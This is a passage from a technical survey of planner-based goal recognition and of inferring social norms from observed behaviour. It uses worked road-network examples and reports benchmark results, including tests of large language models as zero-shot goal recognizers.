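*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed how to estimate the probability of each goal without a plan library. The observer needs the starting state, a list of possible goals, and a domain model, which describes the preconditions and effects of each action. For a road network, the domain model is little more than a list of roads.

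For each goal, the observer runs a planner twice. The first run finds an optimal plan among those that include the observed actions in order, and the second finds an optimal plan among those that don't. To make an ordinary planner do this, Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the domain model for each observed action. An action sets its marker only if the previous observed action has set its own, so the last marker is true only when all the observed actions have occurred in order. The last marker must be true at the end of the plan in the first run and false in the second.

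If O stands for the observed actions and G for a goal, the likelihood depends on the difference between the two costs:

Δ = cost of G with O − cost of G without O

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The constant β controls how strongly agents prefer efficient plans. The observer multiplies each likelihood by the prior probability of the goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To see how this works, suppose that the road through B is closed. The trip from A to D takes two hours through C and four hours through E, which lies halfway. Another town, F, is one hour beyond E and three hours beyond D. An observer at A sees a traveler take the road to E. With β set to 1, the formula gives:

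| Goal | Cheapest plan by the road to E | Cheapest other plan | Δ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 0.12 |
| F | 3 hours | 5 hours | −2 | 0.88 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the traveler is now 88 percent likely to be going to F.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of task. When the observer saw half of the agent's actions and used a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true goal was among the most likely ones in every problem. This planner was slow, taking about 24 minutes per problem when the agent was stacking blocks to spell one of 20 words. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds on these problems, but the true goal was among the most likely in only 54 percent of them. It did much better on the other five kinds of task, with a perfect score on four.

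Zhang and colleagues extended planner-based recognition to task networks. Their recognizer considers only a shortlist of goals, to limit the number of planner runs. It also keeps some probability on a goal when the agent does something unrelated to it, such as picking up a plate while making soup. This tolerance could be a drawback when the aim is to learn obligations. Suppose a kitchen requires cooks to wash their hands first, and no method for making soup includes this step. The recognizer could still identify the goal of making soup, but it would treat the hand-washing as noise.

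### Why two plans are not enough

The formula considers only an optimal plan of each kind, not the number of such plans. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, when 1/4 would be more accurate.

Such an error may do little harm to a ranking of goals, but it can remove the evidence for a norm. In the original travel example, with three equal routes, a run through B has a probability of 1/2 if every route is permitted, because the best alternative is just as short. The probability is still 1/2 if C is forbidden, because the route through E is just as short. The nine travelers who avoid C therefore provide no evidence of a ban. The 2016 method, which counts the routes, gets odds of 37 to 1 in favor of a ban from the same nine runs at a compliance rate of 0.99.

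### Planners that return many plans

A top-k planner returns the *k* lowest-cost plans for a goal. It can do this by finding the lowest-cost plan, changing the problem to exclude that plan, and searching again. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, trace these planners from the first, in 2014, to SymK, which they consider the best.

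With *k* set to 3, a top-k planner would give the observer all three routes from A to D. With *k* set to 2, it would leave one out, possibly the forbidden one. An observer in a new environment doesn't know how many plans to ask for, and trivial variations can fill up the list. Ten actions that can come in any order can be arranged in more than three million ways, all with the same cost, so the planner could return a hundred plans that differ only in the order of their actions. The bias toward low-cost plans is less of a problem. Few agents would use a high-cost plan even if it were permitted, so its absence from observed behavior is weak evidence of a norm.

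Abdelwahed and colleagues used SymK to test a recognizer, not to infer norms. They were concerned that the standard test problems lack different plans for the same goal and are biased by the planners that produced them. They generated five plans for each goal in an older set of problems, then hid some of the actions. The recognizer checked for landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include, and chose the goal with the largest share of its landmarks observed.

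In one block-stacking example, with half of the actions visible, the recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five plans. The next table gives its average precision, meaning the share of the goals it selected that were correct, when it had to succeed on a minimum number of the five plans:

| Actions visible | At least one plan | At least three plans | All five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
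| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Precision would fall from left to right even if all plans were equally hard to recognize, because the requirement gets stricter. The comparison with the older problems is also weak evidence of bias. On the older problems, the recognizer was 85 percent accurate with a tenth of the actions visible and 95 percent accurate with half visible. On the new problems, its accuracy was lower only when it had to succeed on at least three plans with a tenth of the actions visible, or on all five with half visible.

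But the results do show that a recognizer can identify a goal from one plan and miss the same goal from another. An agent that complies with a norm may have to use an unusual plan, so a recognizer that works best on usual plans could fail on the runs that would reveal the norm.

An observer could also sample plans at random. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, describe an observer that has a sample of complete action sequences, some of which reach the goal. Each sequence has a weight, which may be higher for shorter ones. The probability of the goal is then:

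P(G | O) = weight of sampled sequences that begin with O and reach G / weight of all sampled sequences that begin with O

For instance, if 20 equally weighted sequences begin with the road from A to E, and 12 of them reach F, the probability of F is 60 percent. The same sample could supply the alternative plans for inferring norms, but it might not include a forbidden one. If one in a hundred plans for reaching D goes through C, a random sample of 100 plans has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. With 500 plans, the chance is less than 1 percent.

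Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that a real observer can't expect to have such a sample. Their program instead samples relaxed plans, in which a fact that has become true stays true. These are easier to find, but some can't be carried out, since a traveler in one can leave A and still be there. An observer that used them as alternatives might suspect a ban on something that nobody could do.

The experiments also tested planning rather than recognition, so they don't show how well an observer could recognize goals or norms this way. A planner that used 100 relaxed plans to guide its search solved an average of 1,560 out of 1,831 standard problems, compared with 1,510 without them, which is a useful improvement.

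### When a detour hides the goal

Planner-based recognizers assume that agents prefer the most efficient plans. When an agent obeys a norm unknown to the observer, it may appear not to prefer the most efficient plan, because the norm forbids that plan. The observer may then infer the wrong goal, and from that goal the wrong norm.

Suppose that C is forbidden on the map with F, and that ten travelers are going to D. Nine obey the ban and take the road to E, and one goes through C and is not punished. The observer sees which road each traveler takes out of A, but not where they end up.

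An observer that doesn't know about the ban and infers the travelers' goals first decides that the nine on the road to E are going to F and the tenth is going to D. As far as it can tell, everyone who goes to D passes through C. The 2013 algorithms would therefore suggest an obligation to visit C on the way to D, the opposite of the real norm.

The Bayesian method does only slightly better. The road to E is the best way to F with or without a ban, so at a compliance rate of 0.7, each of the nine runs multiplies the odds of a ban by only 1.09. The run through C multiplies them by 0.3. The odds end up at 0.68, so the observer leans toward thinking C is permitted.

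The observer can avoid this mistake by not settling the goals first. It calculates how likely a traveler is to take the road to E under each combination of goal and norm, then averages over the goals:

| | Going to D | Going to F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Ban on C, compliance rate 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Each traveler who takes the road to E now multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.85/0.50, or 1.7. The traveler who goes through C still multiplies them by 0.3. The ten runs give combined odds of 36 to 1 in favor of a ban. If there were no ban and half of the travelers were going to D, we would expect about half to have gone through C.

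The norm then helps the observer correct its guesses about the travelers' goals. If the observer considered a ban and no ban equally likely at first, it now gives each traveler on the road to E a 42 percent chance of going to D, up from 12 percent. It still can't tell where any particular traveler is going, but it no longer treats its guess as a fact.

This result depends on how popular the observer expects each destination to be. If it believed that nine out of ten travelers go to F, that would be enough to explain the busy road to E, and the odds of a ban would be only 1.2 to 1. The observer would learn more from seeing where travelers arrive. Seeing a traveler take the road to E and then arrive at D would multiply the odds of a ban by 6.2.

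Agents can also make detours for reasons other than norms. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes robots that choose plans to make their goals clear to people, though these plans are usually less efficient. Such a robot might take a longer route that could lead to only one destination. The observer would identify the goal correctly, but might infer a ban on the shorter route.

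### What it costs to infer both

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies a similar procedure to goals and starting states. Its observer lists every combination of the two, gives each a weight based on its prior probability, and multiplies the weight by the likelihood of each new action. An observer could do the same with goals and norms, but would have to run a planner twice for every combination.

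With the 35 places and 1,932 candidate norms of the 2016 experiments, that could mean about 135,000 planner runs for each traveler, including runs with no norm. At about a ninth of a second each, the fastest average in Ramírez and Geffner's tests, these would take about four hours. Finding routes on a small map is much quicker, but planning for other tasks may not be. The observer could also skip many of the runs, because if the optimal plan without a norm already obeys that norm, it is still optimal with the norm in force.

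No published system appears to infer the separate goals of many agents together with the norms they share. Several solve part of the problem, but Tan and Ong's model covers single actions instead of plans, and the agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments all have the same goal of getting apples.

Among the robotics methods that learn rules from demonstrations, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) requires the learner to know the reward in advance, for example that shorter paths earn more reward. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) addresses the case where the learner is unsure what the demonstrator is trying to minimize.

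### Goals written as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes the closest existing system. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a household task and infers the goal and the constraints. A model that processes images and text proposes Python programs that might describe the demonstrator's intent. Each program can specify a goal, the order of its subgoals, and conditions that must hold along the way, such as keeping a utensil upright. A planner then estimates how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were correct, and the model uses these estimates to propose better programs.

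After one demonstration, the robot's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without this kind of inference, and after three it was 28 points higher. The robot needs no plan library, because the planner computes what the demonstrator could have done. But it needs a model of the available actions, which in these experiments were picking up, moving and placing objects.

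The method also assumes that all the demonstrations have the same goal. To learn a society's norms, it would have to let the goal vary between agents while keeping some constraints the same. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a requirement of one person's task, such as keeping the utensil upright, from a rule that everyone in the kitchen follows.

### Language models as recognizers

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could recognize goals without any training for the task. They gave four models a domain model, a starting state, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. A recognizer counted as correct if the true goal was among those it rated most likely:

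| Recognizer | 10% of actions visible | All actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B led when few actions were visible partly because it selected about five goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and so was more likely to include the right one. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, which suggests that it relied on prior expectations about the task. The prompt also put scores before reasoning. A different prompt might have given better results, and stronger models have appeared since.

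The models in this test didn't need a plan library, but they needed the domain model and the list of goals, and they returned no alternative plans. An observer could also ask a language model for alternatives. Gusmão and colleagues note that the best models now plan nearly as well as conventional planners on familiar tasks. But a model that has learned human customs might leave out the plans that a norm forbids. If asked how to get through a crowded station, it might not mention pushing to the front of the line.

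Some recognizers don't need a domain model. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) describes a family of methods that replace it with learned policies, rules for choosing an action in each state. These could help an observer recognize goals in an environment that nobody has modeled. But a policy learned from watching travelers who obey the ban never includes going through C, so the observer can't use it to discover that they could have gone that way.
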